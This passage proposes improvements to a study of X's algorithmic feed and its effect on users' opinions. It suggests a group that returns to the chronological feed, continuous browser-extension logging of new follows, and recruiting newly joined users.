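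A better test would add a third group to the X study that used the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and then returned to the chronological feed for seven more. If the algorithm changed their opinions and the change lasted after they switched back, the researchers could check whether it lasted mainly among people who had followed new accounts. A browser extension that ran throughout the study, instead of only during the surveys, could record each new follow and the tab in which the person first saw the account. To study people's first exposure to the algorithm, the researchers would have to recruit people who had just joined the platform.
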